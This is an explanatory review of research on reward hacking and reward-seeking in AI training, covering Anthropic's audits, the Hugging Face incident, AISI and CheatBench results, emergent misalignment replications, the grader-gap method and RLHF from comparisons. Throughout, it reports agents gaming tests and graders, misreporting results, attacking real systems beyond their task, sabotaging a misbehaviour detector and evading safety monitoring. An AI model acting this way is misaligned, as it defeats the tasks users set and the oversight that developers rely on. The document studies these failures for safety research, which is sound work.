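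The gap doesn't prove the model was cheating, because nobody had told it the goal. A high hidden score can also mislead. In a puzzle that tests whether a system avoids being switched off, a large Qwen model got the best hidden score only because it mistook the shut-down square for an object to collect.

To test how much the missing instructions mattered, Çağatan and Zhao told another Qwen model to complete laps in the boat race. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, while a related model that reasons at length reached 48.4 without that instruction. Stating the goal closed more than half of the gap between the two models, so the instructions mattered, although Çağatan and Zhao concluded that their absence was not the main problem.

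The training experiments give better evidence about the effects of reward. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen models on the visible reward in four puzzles. Before training, all four scored close to the minimum, and their visible and hidden scores were not as far apart as they were after training. After training on the supervisor puzzle, the largest model scored about 40 visible points and 25 hidden ones. In the boat race, the two largest models learned the same loop as GPT-5-mini and earned about 22 visible points and almost no hidden ones.

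The models could have earned about 50 visible points by completing laps, but they found the loop immediately and never tried a full lap, so training had nothing better to reinforce. This supports Turner's point that a learner need not reach the highest possible reward. It also shows how a language model's competence can lead to a worse result, because these models read the grid well enough to go straight for the nearest points.

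Çağatan and Zhao tried scoring individual steps, encouraging exploration in the prompt, giving the models a longer record of their own moves, and making their choices more random. None of these changes removed the exploits in the puzzles where they tried them. Training worked better where the visible reward matched the goal, as in a puzzle that moves the obstacles after training, where scores rose steadily at every model size. The experiments used small models and few repetitions, and the largest model's runs on the boat race and the supervisor puzzle stopped early because of the cost.

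### Inside Anthropic's training

Developers can see directly what happens when they train much larger models, but they publish little about it. An exception is *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic released on 31 August 2026.

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies. Some training tasks mentioned a reviewer, and the habit had spread to tasks that did not. The model had also learned to game a reward for honesty by adding disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic does not explain how it calculated this reward, but careful answers often admit doubt, so the model presumably earned reward even for useless caveats. The company returned to a version of the model saved before the behaviour appeared, and changed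 the tasks.

Anthropic uses the term "environment" for a training task together with its tools and grader. By spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could check them, so in April it froze all changes to them for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged over 10 per cent of the environments it was using for training. The figure includes broken and wrongly configured tasks as well as ones that models could exploit, so it is not a rate of reward hacking. Anthropic returned the flagged environments to training only once they were fixed.

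Automated monitors correctly flagged some flawed environments, but reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The monitors missed others.

This is some of the most direct public evidence of reward hacking during the training of leading models. But Anthropic is describing its own work, and does not report how often its models exploited the flaws or how much reward they gained. Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on flawed environments to see how the resulting habits would affect its behaviour elsewhere.

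### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that can use tools and carry out a series of actions on its own. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

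Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. They looked for ways to pass anyway, found that they could exchange messages, and worked together. About 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal the answers. The agents' recorded reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside the limits of the task.

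The incident happened during an evaluation, not in training, so the attack itself earned no reward. It resembled reward hacking because the agents were trying to get a passing score without completing the task. Wijk and colleagues did not examine earlier incidents in OpenAI's training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such cases to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the behaviour.

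### Impossible tasks and unclear instructions

Anthropic found that environments that models could cheat in, or could not solve without cheating, contributed disproportionately to bad behaviour. This may be because an honest attempt at an impossible task always fails, so if a flawed grader accepts a cheat, cheating is the only behaviour that can earn full reward and that training can fully reinforce.

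Models have also cheated when a task was practically impossible. Palisade Research had models play chess against Stockfish, a program they had no realistic chance of beating. Ward (2026) reports in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that o3 never won normally but hacked the game in 88 per cent of its runs. An earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, attempted this in 36 per cent of 123 runs. Because the models could not realistically win honestly, these figures do not estimate how often they cheat on ordinary work.

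The student project *When agents prefer hacking to failure* found that GPT-5-mini consistently hacked its evaluation once the task became impossible, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rarely did. This difference suggests that a model's training or other features affect whether it cheats or accepts failure.

Models seem to behave similarly when a task is difficult but possible. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading models coding problems in an environment that prevented the answers from leaking. Nearly every model still tried to recover the answers, mainly on the hardest problems. The models first searched the project's history for the official fix, and some then inspected its underlying storage or searched the whole file system. Gui argues that they learned this shortcut in training environments where answers did leak. The attempts are consistent with that explanation but don't prove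 it.

Unclear instructions explain some apparent cheating, but not all of it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cybersecurity tasks with a defined scope and explicit rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models examined, each from OpenAI or Anthropic, broke those limits in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. AISI regards its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

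When AISI also asked the models about what they had done, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often described it as permitted. AISI accepts that some of these answers may reflect real misunderstanding. In other cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then went ahead.

AISI set up one test wrongly, which made it impossible to complete. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI said the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system.

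### Measurements and anecdotes

*Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. It classes 217 of them (6 per cent) as reward hacking and many more as overeagerness, the largest category. A language model sorted the complaints, and nobody has verified the incidents. The collection suggests that people encounter such behaviour in everyday work. Unlike the tests above, which count a model's attempts, it cannot show how often this happens, because it leaves out the far larger number of uses that nobody complained about.

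The measured rate of cheating can be low on one test and high on another, even when the counting is careful. The US standards agency NIST describes how researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common tests and found that some leading models cheated in a majority of cases. On the 40 tasks of Cybench, an ordinary cybersecurity test, NIST found three cases of GPT-5 solving a task by finding a solution online, one case for o3, and none for the nine other models it listed. The two results are compatible because the Cybench count covers only one kind of shortcut.

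### Do newer models cheat more or less?

Evidence up to mid-2026 gave some reason to expect models to cheat more as they improved. METR had the impression in 2025 that o3 cheated substantially more often than earlier models, and a year later it recorded its highest rate of cheating with Sol. In the study with impossible tests, more capable models generally cheated more. But AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating in its tests, and suggested that cheating depends on the details of a model's training as well as its ability.

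A wrongly configured evaluation left Claude Mythos 5 connected to the internet, and the model attacked real systems while trying to complete an exercise. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes to its training environments may explain the improvement, but it did not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. The test covers reckless behaviour in only one situation, so it does not measure cheating in general.

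By late 2026, tests showed very large differences between developers. *CheatBench* (2026), from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, plants opportunities to cheat in tasks such as mathematical research, office work and coding. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives results for several models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports figures from another comparison, which the security company Gray Swan based on 25 scenarios. In November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave early results from a third benchmark.

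| Model | *CheatBench* | Gray Swan | peralice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | – | 0.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | – | 4.1% | About 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 11% | 4.1% | About 30% |
| Grok (xAI) | 78% | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | – |
| Gemini (Google) | 75% | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | – |

The ranking of developers is broadly similar in the first two columns, but the rates for a single model vary widely. Opus 5.5 cheated in about 4 per cent of cases on one benchmark and about 30 per cent on another, so comparing an old model on one test with a new model on a different test would show very little about the trend. The percentages also measure slightly different things. *CheatBench* averages ten categories, including a flattery score, and counts a software task as cheating if any recorded attempt cheated. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass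 evaluation systems less often*, Gray Swan pays for its own public assessments and keeps control of its conclusions.

The best models appear to cheat less in these tests than their predecessors. In one environment that peralice used, Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 per cent of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34 per cent. But a low rate can mean that a model has learned to behave well only when it recognises a test, or to cheat in ways that monitors miss. METR wrote in its assessment of Sol that far fewer signs of misbehaviour in future models could make it more worried.

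Some of peralice's results point in that direction. When the prompt began with a statement that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate in the same environment fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed. Several cases that first looked like grader mistakes turned out to be real, because Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers its code used. It also exploited flaws in the scorer on an ordinary coding task. These results came from a few days' work, and peralice describes them as very tentative.

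## Does exploiting a reward in training change behaviour elsewhere?

Suppose a language model learns in training that it can pass a coding test by ending the program before the test runs. If it has learned only that trick, its developers can stop it by fixing the test. But if the model has learned to do whatever the grader will accept, its behaviour may also change on tasks unrelated to code.

A system is reward-seeking when it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards rather than on what users or designers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. A model that skips every difficult test may do so from fixed habit, without considering how anyone scores its work, and a reward-seeker may behave well as long as it believes that the grader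 rewards good behaviour. A system can also learn a wrong goal even when the reward is correct and there is nothing to exploit.

Training a model to exploit tests can also lead it to use exploits it wasn't trained on. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers trained two open models on examples of exploits, then tested them on 13 types that weren't in the examples. Both models found about 35 per cent of the new exploits when told to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25 per cent of cases, while Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5 per cent.

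### A wrong goal from a correct reward

The best-known example of a system learning the wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a system that was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was at the far right of every training level. When they moved the coin to random places, the system generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end.

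Unlike the score in CoastRunners, this reward matched the intended goal. But running right and seeking the coin had earned the same reward in training, and running right was apparently easier to learn. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal.

The number of coins collected can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later experiment with the same game, the trained system got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A program that moved and jumped rightwards at random got it in 55.50 per cent, presumably because the coin was often in its path. The trained system may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay behind it.

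Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show how this differs from a loss of skill. They studied a system that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres correctly, and the system learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the system's view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the system followed it competently and received repeated penalties, although it could observe its own rewards and would have scored better by doing nothing.

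Shah and colleagues' definition requires only that the system's behaviour fits some other goal and that it has the skills to achieve the intended one. They do not claim that such a system wants anything. The problem can also occur without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, a prompt with ten arithmetic examples, in each of which the model asked the user for two unknown values before answering. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknown values, it replied "What's 6?"

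More varied training can help a system learn the intended goal instead of a substitute. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the system's behaviour. But designers must first notice which features always occur together in training. Langosco and colleagues trained another system to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Its training had not specified whether colour or shape mattered, and it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.

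### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025 Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of whether a language model that learns to cheat at coding also starts to misbehave elsewhere. According to the abstract, which thezvi reproduces in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers started with a model that had learned only to predict text. They taught it ways to cheat, either in its prompt or by training it further on synthetic documents, invented texts that resemble ordinary articles and blog posts. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic used to train its own models.

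One hack ended the program and signalled success before the tests could run. Another redefined the equality check, as o3 did in METR's evaluation, and a third altered the test report so that failures appeared as passes. The model learned to use such hacks, as the researchers expected.

When the model learned to hack its reward, other bad behaviour also appeared. It reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with people who wanted to do harm, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their study, it deliberately wrote a weak version of a tool for detecting its misbehaviour. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad habit to broad bad behaviour "emergent misalignment".

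The coding reward did not favour any of these other behaviours. One possible explanation for them is that the model had already learned from human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so training that strengthens cheating may also strengthen that conduct. A remedy described below supports this explanation. Telling the model that the hack was acceptable largely removed the other effects, although the model kept hacking.

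The researchers then gave the model ordinary RLHF, using prompts that resembled chat conversations. Afterwards, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, including by sabotaging research. A likely reason, as with CoinRun, is that the safety training rewarded a model that behaved well only in chat as much as one that behaved well everywhere. More varied safety training worked better, which fits this explanation.

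### Do other researchers find the same effect?

Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly because they had neither Anthropic's training environments nor its models' internal parameters. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AISI, therefore tried to reproduce it with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS, and chose programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 per cent of them.

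When the prompt described the hacks and included an instruction not to use them, all four models still learned to hack in most versions of the training. When information about the hacks came only from synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

Wider misbehaviour was less consistent. The table shows the four document-trained runs in which a model learned to hack. The average covers six tests, including one in which the model can frame a human colleague.

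| Training run | Average rate of misbehaviour | Rate of framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

In the worst run, the framing test alone accounts for nearly 11 of the 12.8 points. The same model also misbehaved slightly more when the researchers trained it with the hacks disabled, so hacking may not explain the whole increase. For two other models, the synthetic documents raised the average before any reinforcement learning. In another set-up, which combined the documents with the prompt, the average fell for the largest GPT-OSS model.

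Golechha and colleagues also found a problem that they had not seen in Anthropic's account. In runs where they penalised the model for moving too far from its starting policy, it still learned to hack, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the task. Models trained without the penalty reasoned openly about the hack and misbehaved more in other tests. The penalty may therefore have reduced the wider effect while making the hacking harder to detect from the model's reasoning.

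A second replication gave a clearer result. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the model had to hack to pass. In one check for wider misbehaviour, the model played a trading assistant that would gain influence if the firm caught one more human manager breaking the rules, and it could invent the evidence. Across the checks as a whole, misbehaviour rose as the model began to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to.

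### Training on environments with real flaws

Jose and Stastny broke their tests on purpose, whereas an experiment Anthropic described in August 2026 used flaws from its own training environments. Anthropic trained a model from its large Opus class on 80 environments that its models had hacked during real training runs or that reviewers had found hackable.

The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores. In simulated tests, it broke out of the computing environment meant to contain it and attacked the systems of its developer and of other organisations. It would tamper with its own reward and give advice on building biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. It also repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Another language model simulated the results of its actions, so it did no real damage.

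Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier version is especially useful because the added training is the main difference between the two. Anthropic's summary includes no rates, so the size of the effect is unclear.

The main weakness of these studies is that the researchers set out to produce models that hack. They described the exploits in advance, broke the tests or selected environments they knew were flawed. Developers' ordinary training also includes many sound environments. According to thezvi, the 2025 study found that the wider effect was roughly half as large when hacking worked only half the time. This suggests that the effect would be smaller in ordinary training, though not necessarily negligible.

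Evidence from Anthropic's ordinary models is mixed. The company suspects that flawed environments contributed to the incidents in which its models attacked real systems during evaluations. Anthropic later assessed those incidents and looked for the origin of one fault, biased reasoning, in which a model disregarded evidence that the systems were real. It found examples in reinforcement learning records, but they did not become more common as training went on. The models also kept to their assigned exercises and did not hide what they had done. Their behaviour was reckless, but much narrower than that of the model that sabotaged research in the 2025 study.

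### Measuring reward-seeking

These experiments show how a model behaves after it has learned to hack, but not what its goal is. A model whose goal is reward and one whose goal is to help its users behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research developed a test to tell them apart, in which the grader's preference conflicts with someone else's.

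They train two copies of the same model on synthetic documents. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. For the other copy, the preferences are the other way round. The researchers then give both copies ordinary coding tasks and count how often each style appears. The difference is the grader gap:

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

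Here f is a behaviour, such as building a list in a single expression, and ¬f is its alternative, such as using a loop. G is the grader and D is the other party, which may be users or OpenAI's leadership. The first term is the rate of f in the copy that believes the grader prefers f and the other party does not, and the second is the rate in the copy with the opposite beliefs. If the rates were 70 and 30 per cent, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the other party would have a negative gap.

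Researchers must teach the model that the grader's preferences conflict with users'. If the model learned only that the grader liked single expressions, it might start writing them because it inferred that users liked them too. The researchers use documents rather than a statement in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test.

Højmark and colleagues mostly report the gap in log-odds, because a rate already close to 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move. They replace each rate p in the formula with ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, a rise from 50 to 75 per cent counts the same as one from 90 to about 96 per cent, since both triple the odds.

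They applied the test to four saved versions of o3 from a single reinforcement learning run, which aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew as training continued. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against a fictional European law. This suggests that training had made the model more responsive to the grader in particular. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations but smaller and less certain on the other two.

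The effect also appeared outside coding style. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish. For this task, the documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing and leaders who wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished.

| Saved version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
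|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty led the model to usually keep its promise, even though the same documents described leaders who wanted the task finished. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

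As a check on the method, Højmark and colleagues measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack coding tests. For GPT-OSS 120B, the average grader gap on one feature of coding style rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. This matches Redwood's earlier impression that GPT-OSS had absorbed the hacking more deeply. The documents did not mention the exploits these models had learned, which suggests that the models had learned more than a few fixed tricks.

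The researchers also trained models to please a particular party and tested whether the method could identify that party. It usually did, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it gave reliable results, so a small gap in a new model could mean either little reward-seeking or a badly designed test. The o3 evidence comes from a single run, but that run was not designed to produce a model that hacks its reward, so it is important evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking even when nobody intends it.

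Reward-seeking is sometimes visible in a model's written reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes how researchers asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data beside the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4. But models can act on such beliefs without writing them down, so the researchers prefer to measure behaviour.

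Reward-seeking may be harder to correct than the mistake in CoinRun, where the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin during training exposes that mistake, because running right no longer earns the reward. But a reward-seeker that correctly predicts the grader's preferences will earn the reward in any new training situation the designers add. Penalising its bad behaviour may teach it only that this grader objects. It could then pass safety tests and still behave badly where it expects no grader, or one it can fool.

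### Which remedies worked?

Preventing the hacks was effective in the 2025 study, and Jose and Stastny also found less misbehaviour when they trained models on a repaired version of their environment. But removing examples of hacking from the training data did not help in the 2025 study, according to thezvi. Repairing an environment is difficult because its flaws are hard to find, as Anthropic's audit showed.

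More varied safety training also reduced the wider effects in the 2025 study. In 2026 Anthropic found evidence that training environments designed to teach good behaviour can substantially reduce both reward hacking and reward-seeking. Adding more of these environments also reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. Even so, Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of the attacks on real systems, partly because they had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution.

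Success in varied tests is also harder to interpret if a model is a reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from an earlier experiment in which safety training carried over significantly less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. The safety training may have taught such a model more about what graders reward without changing its aims.

A less obvious remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable. The model still earns reward for the hack, but using it no longer means disobeying instructions. In the 2025 study, this reduced wider misbehaviour almost to its original level. Jose and Stastny confirmed the effect with Llama models, which scored about as well after this training as those that had never learned to hack. However, they note that the AISI team found no measurable benefit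 in the models it tested.

Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same belief in advance, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find flaws. The model came to describe hacking favourably and defended that view when challenged. Yet after it learned to hack, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents, with average misbehaviour scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between hacking and bad conduct instead of breaking it. A model's stated view of hacking may therefore be a poor guide to how learning to hack will change its behaviour.

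Giving a model permission to hack also doesn't stop it from hacking. In an exchange that thezvi quotes, Oliver Habryka objects that developers can permit cheating in game-like environments, but not on tasks that matter. Vie, a member of OpenAI's red team, which looks for faults in models, replies that people should be able to verify the results of important tasks by other means, and that a model trained with permission would at least probably not be malicious. thezvi doubts both points, because a model can fail an important task by fooling the people who check its work, and training can produce malicious behaviour in other ways.

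## How does a system learn a goal from human comparisons?

Most of the failures described so far began with a reward defined by a written rule, such as points for hitting targets, the average speed of traffic or a set of tests. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues tried to do without such a rule. The paper describes the method behind the joint project that OpenAI and DeepMind announced that June. RLHF for language models developed from this method.

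### Recognising what nobody can write down

Learning from human comparisons is useful for tasks that are easy to judge but hard to specify or demonstrate. Anyone can tell whether a robot has scrambled an egg, but to write a rule that rewards it for doing so, a designer would have to define a scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings. A person can sometimes show the robot what to do instead, but it's hard to demonstrate how to move a machine with many joints and a body unlike a human one.

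These systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying someone to judge all of it would be far too expensive. Christiano and colleagues instead trained a reward model on a small number of human judgements, much as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had suggested.

The researchers asked people to compare two pieces of behaviour rather than score each one, because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing. On the robot tasks, a reward model trained to predict comparisons also worked much better than one trained to predict exact scores, probably because the size of the scores varied so much. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

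### The training cycle

One of the behaviours that the researchers taught was a backflip, performed by a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy controls the robot, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts. At first, the robot just flails about.
2. The software picks pairs of short clips from the robot's recent behaviour and shows them to a person. Each clip lasts one to two seconds. The person picks the better one, calls it a tie or says that they can't tell.
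3. The software adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices it is holding, and the policy then trains on the updated rewards.

As the robot gets better at jumping, the person chooses between clips based on finer differences, such as whether the robot lands upright.

For the standard tests, contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm made most of the comparisons, spending three to five seconds on each. Before judging an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes. Their instructions were to pick the clip in which "better things happen", judging only what they could see in the clip and not how the player had got into that position.

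To choose which pairs of clips to show people, the researchers trained several reward models on different samples of the human choices and picked the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They called this method crude, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. In a direct follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues found no benefit from the method and went back to random selection.

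### From choices to rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward at every step, but a person comparing two clips only chooses between them. Christiano and colleagues derived rewards from these choices using the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for calculating scores from paired comparisons. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one will beat the other.

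Let R_A be the total reward that the reward model gives to clip A, added up over every step in the clip, and let R_B be the total for clip B. The predicted probability that a person will choose A is:

P(A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. If A's total is 2 higher than B's, the odds in favour of A are exp(2) to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, so the probability is 7.4 / 8.4, or 88 per cent.

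People sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, so the researchers assumed that 10 per cent of answers are random. Half of those would favour A by chance, so the prediction becomes 0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 50, or about 84 per cent.

| A's lead in total reward | Chance of choosing A | With 10 per cent random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% |
| 2 | 88% | 84% |
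| 4 | 98% | 93% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

The algorithm fits the reward model by adjusting the predicted rewards to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave that choice. If clip A's reward is 10 higher than clip B's and the person picks B by accident, the penalty is 10 without the allowance for random answers but only about 3 with it, so a single slip distorts the rewards much less. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip, and the software discards any pair the person could not compare.

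The person judges a whole clip, but the formula adds up rewards step by step, so the reward model has to learn which moments affected the judgment. If the person keeps preferring clips of Hopper upside down in mid-air, the model learns to assign more reward to those moments. It may also assign more reward to moments that usually lead up to something good, which helps guide the learner toward the goal.

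### Robots, games and a backflip

The researchers first used tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the learner. They also blanked out the scores on the Atari screens and stopped games from ending early, because the learner could infer that dying is bad if the game stopped when the player died. They could then measure policies trained on comparisons against policies trained on the true reward.

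On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward, though learning was less stable. Many of these runs replaced the person with a program that always chose the clip with more true reward. Policies trained on 1,400 of the program's choices did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward, perhaps because of the hints described above. Comparisons by real people ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task. The human results come from a single run per task.

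The Atari results were more mixed. The researchers used 5,500 human comparisons on each of seven games. People's choices generally worked about as well as the program's, or slightly worse. On most games the policies learned a good deal, though they didn't always match those trained on the score. The policy trained on human feedback never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, training on human feedback worked better than training on the game's own score. A learner moving at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it seldom earns a reward from the score, but the contractors tended to favour any progress towards overtaking.

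The contractors had a written guide for every task. For one robot, it told them to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to use height as the tiebreaker. On a four-legged robot called Ant, people's comparisons worked much better than the program's, apparently because the guide told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright. Since someone had already put the goal into words for these tests, the results show that comparisons can pass on a goal people can describe, which is a weaker claim than the one about scrambled eggs.

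The backflip is better evidence for the stronger claim. Hopper learned to flip, land upright and repeat from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, and about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI also spent two hours trying to write a reward for the same trick. This reward multiplied a measure of backward roll by a factor that depended on the robot's height and, to a lesser extent, on two measures of its movement. The resulting backflip was much less elegant.

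The researchers also used 800 comparisons to teach another robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to train a car in Enduro to stay level with the traffic instead of overtaking it. The car did this much of the time, but changes in the scenery disrupted this. For all these new behaviours, the researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged the results by eye, since there was no true reward to check against.

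Collecting 5,000 human comparisons took about five hours, which would have cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage. A day of computing to train one Atari policy cost about $25. Because labour and computing already cost about the same, Christiano and colleagues concluded that they had little to gain from reducing the number of comparisons further. These figures apply to clips that an untrained person can judge in a few seconds.

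### Why the timing of feedback matters

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time to see which were necessary. In one of these tests, known as ablations, they used about the same number of comparisons but collected them all at the start of training. In the game Pong, two players bat a ball back and forth, and each scores when the other misses. The policy trained on early comparisons sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

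These tests used the program that always chose correctly according to the game's score, so the fault lay in which behaviour it had compared, not in its choices. The researchers explain that the policy encounters different situations as it learns, so a reward model fitted to early play captures only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong presumably misses the ball constantly and seldom wins a point. Comparing clips of such play teaches the reward model that missing is bad, but gives it few chances to learn that scoring is good.

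Suppose the reward model has learned to subtract 1 for each missed ball and to give 0 for everything else. A policy that returns every ball but never scores earns 0. One that wins three points and loses one earns −1, so training favours the first policy, even though the second is two points ahead in the real game.

If people keep comparing clips, they see the long rallies as soon as the policy begins to play them. Some of these clips will include a winning shot, and people will prefer those. The reward model then learns to add 1 for each point won. The cautious policy still earns 0, but the bolder one now earns 2, so training moves the policy towards winning.

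The same process can correct a reward model that overrates some behaviour. If the policy finds that behaviour, it appears in the next clips and people can rate it lower. Like the regular revisions in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, this works only if people can respond quickly enough.

Ibarz and colleagues tested the idea more directly a year later. They took reward models from successful runs on nine Atari games, froze them and used each to train a new policy from scratch. None of the new policies did significantly better than those trained with continuing feedback, even though their reward models were already trained at the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policies did far worse. They found loopholes in the reward models, and their predicted reward climbed while their game scores collapsed.

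So a reward model that had worked for training one policy could fail with the next, which took a different path through the game. The model was accurate for the behaviour in the comparisons it was fitted to, but not for the whole game.

Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the feedback had stopped. When feedback continued, scores sometimes fell temporarily as predicted reward rose, especially if some labels were wrong, but the scores recovered. In most of these experiments a program made the comparisons, so the results show what happens when the judge can always tell which clip is better.

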